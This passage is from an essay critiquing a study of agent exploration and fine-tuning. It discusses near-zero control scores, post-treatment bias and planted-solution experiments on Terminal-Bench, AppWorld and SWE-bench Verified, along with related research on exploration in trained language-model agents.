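| How the 41 successes fall | Tasks solved at least once | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
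| As concentrated as possible | 5 | 6 |
| Three per solved task, as for gpt-oss-120b with low effort on AppWorld | about 14 | about 17 |
| At random over all 800 runs | about 33 | about 41 |
| One per task | 41 | 51 |

The task-trained model has a pass@10 of 61.2 percent on the same benchmark. If the control's pass@10 were 51 percent, the control could already solve five-sixths as many tasks at least occasionally, and the task data would mostly have made that success reliable. If it were 6 percent, the control could solve only a tenth as many, and the task data would have made most of the tasks solvable. The control's reported score of 5.12 percent is compatible with both. Engländer and colleagues could settle this by publishing the control's pass@10, which needs no new runs if they made ten attempts per task.

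Even ten failures on a task are weak evidence that a model cannot solve it. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 6 percent of cases. Suvarna and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3.5-9B 32 times on each task, and it solved one task exactly once. Ten of those attempts chosen at random would miss the success 69 percent of the time. The model failed all 32 attempts at another task, but its true success rate on that task could still be several percent.

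### Differences, ratios and log-odds near zero

The size of the task data's effect depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out rates close to 0 and 1. The ranges in the table come from the exact intervals for the control, with the task-trained scores held fixed.

| | Terminal-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Control and task-trained scores (%) | 5.12 and 28.0 | 0.18 and 43.8 |
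| Difference (points) | 22.9 (21.1 to 24.3) | 43.6 (42.8 to 43.8) |
| Ratio | 5.5 (4.1 to 7.6) | 250 (45 to 9,900) |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.3) | 6.1 (4.4 to 9.8) |

The difference on AppWorld barely changes across the whole interval, while the ratio varies more than two-hundredfold. One more success by the control would have halved the ratio, and one fewer would have left it undefined. "About 44 points better" is therefore a stable summary of the AppWorld result, unlike "two hundred and fifty times better".

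A difference in percentage points can mislead about how the training data produced a gain. Suppose a run succeeds only if the model gets both the tool format and the domain right, and that these are independent. The untuned model has a 0.1 probability of getting each right, so it scores 1 percent. General data alone raise the first probability to 0.8, which gives 8 percent. Task data alone raise the second to 0.8, which also gives 8 percent. Together they give 64 percent. In points, the interaction between the two kinds of data is 64 − 8 − 8 + 1 = 49, and subtracting the general-only score attributes 56 points to the task data. But each kind of data multiplies the score by eight whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction when the effects are measured as ratios.

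When success requires several steps to succeed together, ratios may describe the process better, but they are hardest to estimate when success rates are near zero. The best solution is to measure each step separately, because the rates for individual steps are further from zero.

### Exploration among runs that get far enough

A near-zero control score is a more serious problem for claims about exploration, because an agent can't read an unexpected file until it reaches a state where the file is visible. Researchers can try to correct for this by measuring how often the agent reads the file among only the runs that reach that state. But if the control reaches it far less often, the two sets of runs are no longer alike.

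In a hypothetical example, a control model and a task-trained model each make 100 runs in environments with a planted file. Twenty of the environments are simple, with few other files, and the other 80 are cluttered. Once either model has listed the directory, its chance of reading the planted file is 60 percent in a simple environment and 20 percent in a cluttered one. The task-trained model always manages to list the directory, but the control does so only in the simple environments.

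| | Control | Task-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that list the directory | 20 simple | 20 simple + 80 cluttered |
| Of these, runs that read the file | 12 | 12 + 16 = 28 |
| Reading rate among runs that list it | 60% | 28% |
| Reading rate among all runs | 12% | 28% |

Fine-tuning appears to have cut the agent's curiosity by more than half among runs in which the agent lists the directory, but to have more than doubled it over all runs. By construction, both models are equally likely to read a visible file in any given environment, and fine-tuning changed only which environments the agent could see files in.

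Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning a variable that the treatment can change. Random assignment makes two groups comparable, but selecting on something that happened afterwards undoes that. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. They found the practice in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals.

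AI research has had the same problem for decades. Cohen describes an experiment with Phoenix, a planner that fought simulated forest fires, in which wind speed seemed unrelated to the time needed to contain a fire (r = 0.006). The data included only fires that the planner contained within 150 simulated hours. This excluded most of the long fires in high wind, which hid the wind's effect. Analysing only the completed runs of an agent benchmark with a step or time limit introduces a similar selection.

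In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied 8,640 runs of agents on scientific tasks. Giving the two smaller models more time raised the share of runs that finished but lowered the average score of the finished runs. The extra time might have harmed the work, or let weak runs finish that would previously have dropped out. They repeated the analysis on only those configurations that finished under every time limit, and the pattern largely remained, so the added weak runs are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

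Restricting the comparison this way resembles a standard remedy. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) discusses a study that emailed election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names and compared how friendly the replies were. An official who doesn't reply has no friendliness to measure, just as a run that never lists the directory has no reaction to the file. Coppock sorts subjects into those who would reply to both names, to only one, or to neither. An effect on friendliness exists only for the first group. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) calls the corresponding group the always-survivors in medical studies where some patients die before researchers can measure the outcome.

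Coppock offers three approaches, and each has a counterpart for agents. One is to look for cases that would reach the state under either treatment. In the example, these are the simple environments, where both models read the file 60 percent of the time and the effect is correctly zero. This is easier for agent researchers, because they can run both models on the same task many times and keep the tasks on which both always reach the state. But if the control scores near zero, there may be very few such tasks, and the result applies only to them.

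One can also count a run that never reaches the state as not reading the file, which gives the comparison of 12 with 28 percent. The difference is a causal effect, but it mixes the effect on whether the agent reaches the file with the effect on whether it then reads it. Zehavi and Nevo make the same point about the medical equivalent, which mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome.

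The third option is to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects that the data allow. Suppose a researcher knew only the totals in the example and assumed that fine-tuning never prevents a model from reaching a listing it would otherwise have reached. The task-trained model's 20 comparable runs could all be among its 28 readers or all among its 72 non-readers, so the effect on reading could be anywhere from −60 to +40 percentage points. Coppock's bounds for the email study were also uninformative, from −66 to +65 points, even though 70.5 percent of officials replied to one name and 64.8 percent to the other.

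These difficulties shrink when both models nearly always reach the state. Engländer and colleagues compare tool sets by how often the agent uses a planted solution after discovering it, and every configuration discovered it in at least 87.9 percent of runs. The same rate for their control would be hard to interpret if the control rarely got as far as listing a directory.

### Reporting that separates the explanations

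A few additional measurements would make a near-zero control score much more informative. The easiest to collect is the valid-call rate, the share of tool calls that the harness could parse and execute. If 99 percent of the control's calls were valid, 74 percent of 30-call runs would contain no invalid calls. Malformed calls then couldn't explain a success rate of 0.18 percent, even if a single one made a run fail. If only 80 percent were valid, malformed calls would be a plausible explanation. However, a high valid-call rate doesn't show that the control's commands ran, because a valid call can still contain a command that the shell never runs.

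Failure categories cover more of the possible reasons for a near-zero score. *ToolFailBench* (2026) labels each response by whether the model skipped a tool it needed, ignored the result, invented an output or called a tool unnecessarily. Suvarna and colleagues used a language model to judge failed terminal runs by a longer list, which includes stopping too early, carrying on too long and losing track of earlier steps. They found that the most common failures for both small and frontier models were repeating steps, disobeying the task's instructions and checking the work poorly, though small models made them more often. Such a label may describe how a run went wrong without identifying an ability that the control lacks and the task-trained model has.

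Selection also affects failure categories. If malformed calls end 90 of a control's 100 runs and 5 of the other 10 succeed, repairing the calls would not necessarily raise the score to 50 percent. Those 10 runs probably came from shorter or easier tasks, and the other 90 might have failed later for other reasons.

Wiedmann and colleagues record whether a run finishes, whether its result clearly beats a trivial answer, and only then how good the result is. On an RNA-folding task, 61.7 percent of runs finished, and only 8.7 percent of those failed to beat the trivial answer. On a galaxy-distance task, more runs finished (76.3 percent), but 53.8 percent of those did no better than the trivial answer. Recording the stages separately shows that most failures on the RNA task happened before the run submitted anything, while most on the galaxy task happened afterwards.

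Partial credit, such as the share of a task's tests that pass, can also raise a control's score above near zero. It needs a similar check against a trivial answer, because some tests may pass before the agent has done anything. A control that scores 30 percent has achieved little if an agent that exits immediately scores 28 percent.

Easier tasks can raise scores that are near zero. Cohen recommends a pilot experiment because it is difficult to predict which problems will be too hard under both conditions. Suvarna and colleagues used OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of 100 tasks designed to be manageable for smaller models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.0 percent on it, compared with 21.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On a set like this, the control might score far enough above zero to allow a comparison with the untuned model.

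Engländer and colleagues already have an even easier test. In one condition they told gpt-oss-120b to find the planted solution file and execute it, which takes almost no knowledge of the task. The model did so in 95 percent of runs and passed 81.7 percent of them. They could give the general-only control the same instruction. If that model passed at a similar rate, basic trouble with the terminal could not explain its low score on the ordinary tasks. If it still failed almost every time, its score on those tasks would be weak evidence of whether it could solve them.

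## Exploratory behaviour measured directly

Engländer and colleagues measured exploration separately from success by putting a complete solution to each task into the agent's environment. They counted the runs in which the agent came across the solution and the runs in which it did anything with it.

### Planting solutions

On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the planted solution is an executable file called solution.sh in the directory where the agent starts. AppWorld agents reach the simulated apps through a command-line program, so the researchers added a "solution" command to it. The program's help page lists this command and states that it returns the complete solution to the task.

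A run counts as a discovery when one of the agent's commands brings the file name or the help entry into its context. It counts as an interaction when a command refers to the solution, for example to read, execute or call it. The researchers detect this by searching the commands for the solution's name, so a run would count as an interaction even if the agent deleted the file or opened it and ignored its contents.

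With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b discovered the solution in 81.2 percent of runs on Terminal-Bench and interacted with it in 37.1 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 98.2 and 17.4 percent. On AppWorld, the help entry appeared in 97.5 percent of runs, but the model called the command in 0.53 percent, consistent with 3 of 570 runs. GLM-4.7 saw the entry in every AppWorld run and called the command in 0.3 percent.

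The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers write that these gains correlate with the interaction rates, but AppWorld had a larger gain than SWE-bench Verified despite a lower interaction rate. Three calls in 570 runs can't account for more than about half a point on AppWorld, so most of that gain is probably chance. On SWE-bench Verified, more than a sixth of runs interacted with the solution but the score hardly moved, which means many of the interactions can't have changed the outcome.

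The instructions also affect what the rates mean. The Terminal-Bench prompt includes an instruction to investigate every file the agent discovers before starting the main task. An agent that doesn't open solution.sh has disobeyed that instruction, so the interaction rate measures obedience as well as curiosity. The AppWorld prompt includes an instruction to open the help page first, which makes discovery there almost automatic. The SWE-bench Verified prompt lists five steps, from finding the relevant code to considering edge cases, and an agent that follows them closely has little reason to open an unrelated file.

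### Tools, reasoning effort and prompts

Agents used the solution less when they had a dedicated file-editing tool as well as a bash shell. The table gives the percentage of discovered solutions that the agent interacted with on SWE-bench Verified, which is the interaction rate divided by the discovery rate.

| Model and agent program | Shell only | Shell and editor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.7 | 11.4 |
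| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 18.1 | 8.5 |
| SWE-Bench-SFT, Terminus | 23.1 | 20.1 |
| SWE-Bench-SFT, SWE-agent | 11.8 | 6.1 |

Engländer and colleagues write that a shell alone roughly doubles interaction. That is true in SWE-agent, but in Terminus the increase is about 55 percent for one model and 15 percent for the other. Among the runs that interacted, the median first interaction came at step 18 with the editor and step 15 without it, so the editor seems to prevent interaction more than it delays it. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editing tool starts editing at once and examines less of its surroundings.

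Reasoning effort had a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate was 11.1 percent at low effort, 27.9 percent at medium and 37.1 percent at high. It discovered solutions more often as effort increased, and it also used a larger share of those it discovered: 17.7, 36.7 and 45.7 percent respectively. On AppWorld, interaction stayed near zero at every effort level.

Prompts also affected how often gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution. It did so in 23.1 percent of runs with a Terminal-Bench prompt that did not mention exploration, 29.3 percent with an added instruction to explore first, and 30.1 percent with a further request to be curious. An instruction to investigate every file gave the highest rate, 37.1 percent. A prompt with instructions to reflect on each result reached only 30.6 percent, even though its printed version also contains the instruction to investigate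 every file. Either the researchers ran a different version from the one printed, or the long instructions about reflection weakened that instruction.

The prompt with the highest interaction rate also gave the best score on the unmodified benchmark, 44.5 percent compared with 40.0 percent for the plain prompt. Engländer and colleagues take this as a sign that curiosity helps with ordinary work. However, the difference is less than two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, and the instruction to read every file could help for reasons unrelated to curiosity.

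They also conclude that agents ignore most discovered solutions even under the best settings. This holds for gpt-oss-120b, but on Terminal-Bench both GLM-4.7 and the model trained on similar tasks used about 63 percent of the solutions they discovered.

### Whether agents refuse the solution or overlook it

An agent might ignore a solution it finds because it suspects a trap. To check, the researchers had GLM-4.7 judge the runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 itself had discovered a solution without using it. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions over the three turns after each discovery and assigned the run to one of five categories. On every benchmark, it found no run in which the agent rejected the solution out of suspicion. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the published rates imply about 350 runs with a discovered but unused solution. If these runs were independent, a true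 rate of suspicion much above 1 percent would probably have produced at least one case.

The agent's reasoning usually did not mention the solution. This was true of over 96 percent of the judged SWE-bench runs for both models, and 78.3 percent of the AppWorld runs for gpt-oss-120b. On Terminal-Bench, the file went unmentioned in only half of gpt-oss-120b's judged runs. In another 44.6 percent the model mentioned the file but made no plan to use it, and in 4.9 percent it stated a preference for its own approach. The paper's discussion section says that the reasoning does not mention the solution, which overstates the result for this benchmark.

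The judge could classify only the reasoning that the agents wrote down. The researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found the quoted evidence correct in all of them. None of the five categories specifically covers agents that regard using the solution as cheating. Such runs would probably fall under preference for the agent's own approach, which was rare.

The file's name doesn't explain the neglect either. On SWE-bench Verified, the interaction rate was 8.4 percent for SOLUTION.sh and 7.0 percent for a file whose name identified it as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first. On Terminal-Bench, splitting the solution across two files left the interaction rate at 38.3 percent, while encrypting it and providing a decryption hint reduced the rate to 19.6 percent.

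The researchers also tested whether gpt-oss-120b could use a solution once its attention was drawn to it. When the agent first found the planted file on Terminal-Bench, they inserted a message asking it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Interaction with the file rose from 37.1 to 53.3 percent, and success from 55.9 to 60.0 percent. In tests without a planted file, they wrote the solution into the agent's first reasoning step, which raised the success rate from the usual 44.5 percent to 61.7 percent. Including the solution in the task prompt raised it to 76.3 percent.

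These results show that gpt-oss-120b has much of the ability to use a solution but often does not do so unprompted. A prompt can therefore elicit the behaviour in this model without training. The researchers did not run these tests on their fine-tuned models or on the model they started from.

### Whether narrow training reduces curiosity

Engländer and colleagues claim that fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks reduces curiosity. They regard AppWorld as a narrow subset of Terminal-Bench because 4 of Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks involve the same kind of work with programming interfaces. Their main evidence is that AppWorld-SFT interacts with planted solutions less often than T-Bench-SFT on both benchmarks. The last column of the table is again interaction divided by discovery.

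| Benchmark | Model | Discovery (%) | Interaction (%) | Discovered solutions used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | T-Bench-SFT | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63.1 |
| | AppWorld-SFT | 65.2 | 40.8 | 62.6 |
| | SWE-Bench-SFT | 72.9 | 47.5 | 65.2 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63.5 |
| AppWorld | T-Bench-SFT | 90.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| | AppWorld-SFT | 98.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
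| | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | T-Bench-SFT | 93.9 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| | SWE-Bench-SFT | 93.0 | 21.5 | 23.1 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11.0 |

On Terminal-Bench, T-Bench-SFT and AppWorld-SFT use almost the same share of the solutions they discover. If AppWorld-SFT had discovered solutions as often as T-Bench-SFT and kept its own rate of using them, its interaction rate would have been 0.797 × 0.626, or 49.9 percent. Discovery therefore accounts for about 9 of the 9.5 points between their interaction rates. The researchers define curiosity by what an agent does with an unexpected observation, so the difference in discovery isn't evidence that AppWorld-SFT is less curious. Habit could explain it. AppWorld work begins with a help page, whereas terminal work often begins with listing a directory,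 which would reveal solution.sh.

On AppWorld the gap remains after the division. Across three random seeds each, T-Bench-SFT uses 6.6 to 7.4 percent of the solutions it discovers, and AppWorld-SFT uses 3.0 to 5.0 percent. If there were no real difference, the ranges would separate in this direction by chance one time in twenty. Because these rates cover only runs in which the agent discovered a solution, the two sets of runs may also differ in difficulty, although discovery is high enough here to limit the problem.

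The AppWorld result could reflect familiarity rather than reduced curiosity, because an agent that has practised on AppWorld already knows roughly what the help page contains and may not read it closely. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect of familiarity in an agent whose weights were not changed. The agent received records of its own earlier attempts as it worked through a series of AppWorld tasks. It soon almost stopped looking up the documentation, while its average success rate was 78.2 percent, compared with 57.7 percent without the records. The agent had less need to look, but the same habit could cause it to miss a new command. On a database benchmark, agents with such records increasingly submitted answers without running a test query, and more of their submissions were wrong.

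The SWE-bench Verified results also complicate the claim about narrow training. On that benchmark, the model trained on software tasks uses 23.1 percent of the solutions it discovers, compared with 15.7 percent for the model trained on varied terminal work. Engländer and colleagues acknowledge that training in the tested domain can increase curiosity, and they attribute the AppWorld result to narrow training. But they have only one pair of models in which one training distribution is supposed to contain the other, and they give no rates for the starting model. "Reduces" therefore means lower than with broader training, and both kinds of training could have raised interaction above its original level.

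Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, though not by enough to affect these conclusions. For AppWorld-SFT on AppWorld, the probability of at least one interaction in ten attempts is 29.8 percent in the text but 26.9 percent in the tables, and pass@10 is 65.8 percent in one table but 66.7 percent in another. The same model's discovery rate on Terminal-Bench appears as both 65.6 and 65.2 percent. In each case one figure is the average of all three seeds and the other matches the average of the first two, so the two-seed figures probably date from before the third seed was finished. The text also reports a score of 46.9 percent for SWE-Bench-SFT with planted solutions in Terminus, but the tables list 42.7 percent for that model and 46.9 percent for gpt-oss-120b.

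### Students and their teacher

gpt-oss-120b was the teacher for all three task-trained models, so the table also compares students with their teacher. On Terminal-Bench, T-Bench-SFT interacted with planted solutions in 50.3 percent of runs and the teacher in 37.1 percent. The other two students also had higher rates than the teacher there. On AppWorld, the students' rates were 6.3 and 3.7 percent, about twelve and seven times the teacher's. The only student rate below the teacher's was T-Bench-SFT's on SWE-bench Verified, at 14.8 percent compared with 17.4 percent.

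The researchers say the training data came from ordinary task solving and contained no planted solutions, so the students had no demonstrations of this behaviour to copy. If they had learned the teacher's general response to unexpected files, they should have used the solutions about as often as the teacher did. They might have used them less often, because keeping the shortest successful run selects against detours.

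The students' higher rates are easier to explain if fine-tuning enabled the behaviour than if it taught it. The starting model may already have been inclined to open such files, or to obey an order to do so, and the task data may have supplied the terminal skills it lacked. GLM-4.7 makes this more plausible because, without this fine-tuning, it used the solutions it discovered on Terminal-Bench at almost the same rate as the students. Obedience could explain part of the Terminal-Bench result, because the starting model had been trained to follow instructions and the prompt ordered it to read every file. It is a weaker explanation on AppWorld, where the prompt did not order agents to try the commands they found.

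Fine-tuning could still have taught the behaviour indirectly, because successful terminal runs contain a lot of ordinary file reading, and a student could generalise from reading relevant files to reading any file. Students might also use the solution more because they are weaker and need more help. T-Bench-SFT solves 28.0 percent of the unmodified Terminal-Bench tasks, while the teacher solves 44.5 percent. But needing help can't be the main cause of high interaction in general, because gpt-oss-120b at low effort is weaker than both and interacts least, while GLM-4.7 is as strong as the teacher and interacts much more.

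Engländer and colleagues also tried to train curiosity deliberately, in three ways:

- They kept sampled trajectories whose first turns showed curiosity.
- They removed files partway through trajectories and later restored them, to imitate a changing environment.
- They inserted adversarial turns, which they excluded from the training loss, so that the agent had to recover from a disrupted state.

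None of these three methods raised the interaction rate, even though their data was designed to teach curiosity. It would be somewhat surprising if ordinary task data had taught it as a by-product. However, the researchers don't report the resulting rates or the amount of data, and none of the methods, as described, demonstrated the use of a planted solution.

The rates before training would largely show whether fine-tuning caused the behaviour. The researchers note that they cannot measure these rates in pretrained base models, which cannot operate as agents and so have no opportunity to discover or ignore anything. Other studies use environments simple enough for an instruction-tuned model to act in before further training, so they can compare its exploration before and after.

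### Exploration before and after training

In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown average rewards and has to try them to find out which is best. They measured exploration by action coverage, the share of arms the agent tried at least once. With 10 arms and 50 choices, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40 percent of the arms on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65 percent. The models settled early on the best arm they had found so far.

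The largest model often failed to follow a good strategy even when it knew one. The researchers asked it to calculate, at each step, which arm a standard exploration algorithm would choose. It calculated correctly about nine times in ten, but in 64 percent of those cases it then picked the best arm among those it had already tried. In the typical run with a planted solution, by contrast, the agent's reasoning never mentions the useful observation.

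Reinforcement learning on the bandits' rewards raised the smallest model's coverage by 12 percent after 30,000 updates, after an initial dip at 10,000. The program chose an arm at random whenever the model's answer was invalid, so formatting errors may have raised the untrained model's coverage. Training penalised invalid answers, so the dip may reflect better formatting rather than less willingness to explore. An additional reward for trying a new arm raised coverage from about 50 to 70 percent.

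Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026, *Look Before You Leap*) found that training on task rewards had the opposite effect. They had agents explore three text environments (the ALFWorld household, a simulated science laboratory and a crafting game) for up to 100 steps, with no other task. For each environment they listed checkpoints, such as locations, objects and possible actions, and measured the percentage that the agent found. They compared two models before and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

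| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints found before training (%) | 22.2 | 28.5 |
| Checkpoints found after training (%) | 12.6 | 18.8 |
| Task success before training (%) | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| Task success after training (%) | 68.4 | 73.9 |

Success roughly tripled while exploration fell by a third or more, which is direct evidence that a model's task score can't substitute for its exploration score. Exploration fell partly because of early stopping. Qwen2.5-7B's average exploration length dropped from about 50 steps to 9. But in ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B took more steps after training, 35.5 instead of 19.2, and still found slightly fewer checkpoints.

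Ye and colleagues also alternated task training with training that rewarded exploration directly. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 70.9 percent of tasks, compared with 68.4 percent after task training alone, and Qwen3-4B solved 77.2 percent, compared with 73.9 percent. Task training therefore doesn't have to reduce exploration.

The results probably differ because the rewards encourage different behaviour. A bandit agent cannot reliably find the best arm without trying several, so the task reward favours exploration. In a familiar household, an agent can often succeed by going straight to an object's likely location, and a trained agent may do this even when someone asks it to look around.

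Other reinforcement learning studies also report mixed effects. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that its agent called more tools, wrote more messages and corrected itself more often after training. All three can increase without the agent seeing more of its environment. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that an agent trained with GRPO made about as many code, documentation and environment lookups as the untuned agent, while average success rose from 28.8 to 37.0 percent.

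In Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), *Diversity Over Frequency*, a visual agent almost stopped using its tool for zooming into images during training. The share of runs with a tool call fell from about 20 to 2 percent, while accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose to 59.2 percent. When the researchers banned the tool throughout training, accuracy reached 58.1 percent. They suggest that early tool use helped the model learn to answer without it. The 1.1-point difference is small, but if it is real, a behaviour that is rare after training may still have contributed to the agent's ability.

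### Reasoning and the variety of actions

Reasoning before each action could affect exploration too, which matters for attribution because teacher trajectories contain reasoning as well as actions. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, report what they call exploration contraction, meaning that an agent's actions become less varied when it reasons first. Their measure is entropy, H, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one continuation and high when it spreads the probability widely. They compute

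ΔH = H(action | observation) − H(action | observation, reasoning),

and find that it generally stays positive during reinforcement learning. The comparison is between acting with and without reasoning, so it doesn't show that training itself made the agent explore less.

Lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean less exploration. Knowing the reasoning usually makes the next action easier to predict, whatever that action is. An agent that reasons "I have not opened this file yet" and then opens it has low action entropy, yet it is exploring. In the bandit study, reasoning raised coverage of the 10 arms from about 25 percent to between 40 and 65 percent, depending on the model. More reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use planted solutions.

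Zhang and Zhang show that variety can matter during training. A small model trained with GRPO solved 83.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks when it acted without reasoning and 72.8 percent when it reasoned first. With supervised fine-tuning, the order reversed, and the scores were 19.9 percent without reasoning and 39.7 percent with it. An agent's final score therefore depends on the combination of training method and reasoning format, so a control should match the task-trained model in both.

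### Demonstrations that contain exploration

Supervised fine-tuning can teach exploration when the examples contain it. Schmied and colleagues trained a Gemma model on 32,000 runs of the standard bandit algorithm, which tries uncertain arms systematically. The model performed about as well as the algorithm, whether or not the examples included written reasoning.

*Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reverse case in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It counted moves to the next page, back or to the home page as exploratory. These made up 0.10 percent of the actions in human expert demonstrations and none of the actions of a Llama model fine-tuned on such demonstrations. Adding reinforcement learning, in some cases with corrections from a stronger model, raised the share only to between 0.11 and 1.04 percent. The count does not include the untuned Llama model,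 so the zero after fine-tuning could mean either that the demonstrations suppressed exploration or that the model had never explored in the first place.

The researchers then collected new demonstrations from GPT-4o, which recorded its progress as a tree so that it could abandon one branch and return to an earlier point. After training on these, followed by reinforcement learning, the Llama model gathered much more information than it needed. It scored 0.22 for this behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 for one of the earlier methods. Its average reward on the same tasks was 0.72, compared with 0.70 for that earlier method.

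Guan and colleagues report larger gains on hard tasks, where the average reward rose from 0.23 to 0.45, and a loss on easy tasks, where it fell from 1.00 to 0.89. But they sorted the tasks by the earlier method's scores. Tasks would tend to count as hard if that method had been unlucky on them and easy if it had been lucky, so a second model would look better on the hard tasks and worse on the easy ones even if exploration made no difference.

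## Training on a different domain, or with a different signal

The general-only control in Engländer and colleagues' study differs from the task-trained models in more than the domain. An active control removes most of the other differences. In medicine, an active control group receives another treatment instead of a placebo. For an agent, the equivalent is the same kind of training in a different domain. The control model then learns the same tool format, how to keep working through a long run and the same teacher's style of reasoning, but it does not train on the tested domain. If the in-domain model still scores higher, domain knowledge becomes a much more likely reason.

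### How much of the gain other domains recover

The three task-trained models can serve as active controls for one another. They differ mainly in the domain of their task data. If T is data from the tested domain and T′ is data from another domain, the share of the gain that T′ recovers is

[Y(G+T′) − Y(G)] / [Y(G+T) − Y(G)].

For AppWorld-SFT on the unmodified Terminal-Bench, this is (24.8 − 5.12) / (28.0 − 5.12) = 0.86.

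| Training data | Terminal-Bench, pass@1 (%) | Share of gain | AppWorld, pass@1 (%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 5.12 | 0% | 0.18 | 0% |
| General + AppWorld | 24.8 | 86% | 43.8 | 100% |
| General + SWE-smith | 27.1 | 96% | not reported | – |
| General + Terminal-Bench-like | 28.0 | 100% | 34.7 | 79% |

These shares hardly depend on the control's exact score, unlike the ratios between the control and the task-trained models. AppWorld-SFT recovers 85 to 87 percent on Terminal-Bench wherever the control's score falls within its 95 percent interval. The shares vary more between training runs. Across three seeds, AppWorld-SFT recovers 83 to 91 percent on Terminal-Bench, and T-Bench-SFT recovers 74 to 85 percent on AppWorld. The SWE-smith model has only one seed, and its 0.9-point deficit is smaller than the spread among the AppWorld-SFT seeds, so it may not be worse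 than the in-domain model.

Engländer and colleagues attribute capability to "task-specific training data". These results support that claim if the phrase means agent trajectories as opposed to the general mixture, but mostly don't if it means data about the tested kind of task. On Terminal-Bench, in-domain data add only 3.2 points over AppWorld data, out of a total gain of 22.9. The domain matters more on AppWorld, where in-domain data add 9.1 points out of 43.6, perhaps because an agent that has practised with the apps already knows how they work.

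On AppWorld, the in-domain advantage disappears when the models get ten attempts at each task. T-Bench-SFT solves 64.3 percent of the 57 tasks at least once (about 37), and AppWorld-SFT solves 62.0 percent (about 35). In-domain training seems to have made success more frequent without making more tasks solvable. Engländer and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that broader training leads agents to explore more kinds of solution, but a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence for that. On Terminal-Bench, the in-domain model stays ahead over ten attempts, at 61.2 percent compared with 55.0 percent.

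### Overlap between the domains

A defender of the original claim could reply that these domains overlap, so training on one is partly training on another. Engländer and colleagues base their case for treating AppWorld as a subset of Terminal-Bench on four of Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks: filling in a spreadsheet through an API (a programming interface), scraping a web service, configuring cloud storage and extracting credentials from a running server.

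This overlap can't explain much of AppWorld-SFT's success on Terminal-Bench. Four tasks are worth 5 percentage points, so even if the control always failed them and AppWorld-SFT always solved them, the other 14.7 points of its gain would still come from the remaining 76 tasks. The overlap could explain more in the other direction, because the vendor's Terminal-Bench-like tasks may include API work. If 5 percent of them did, T-Bench-SFT would have trained on about 700 turns of it, compared with AppWorld-SFT's 15,841.

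A broader overlap is harder to dismiss, because all three models learned to work in a bash shell and AppWorld agents reach their apps by typing commands in one. Shell skill counts as domain knowledge on Terminal-Bench but as practice with the harness on AppWorld. The shares therefore show that most of the gain does not depend on the particular tasks, but they can't separate the effects of format, persistence, the teacher's style and shell skills. A control trained on web browsing, with the same teacher and trajectories of similar length, would remove the shell practice but also change the tools.

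A narrower concern is that the training tasks may include copied test problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Engländer and colleagues describe no such check on the vendor's tasks. If those tasks include copies of Terminal-Bench problems, the in-domain score would be inflated, and 86 and 96 percent would be underestimates.

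### When training elsewhere lowers the score

Training on a different domain does not always help. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning in one text environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, a simulated shop; ALFWorld, a household; SciWorld, a science laboratory; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck.

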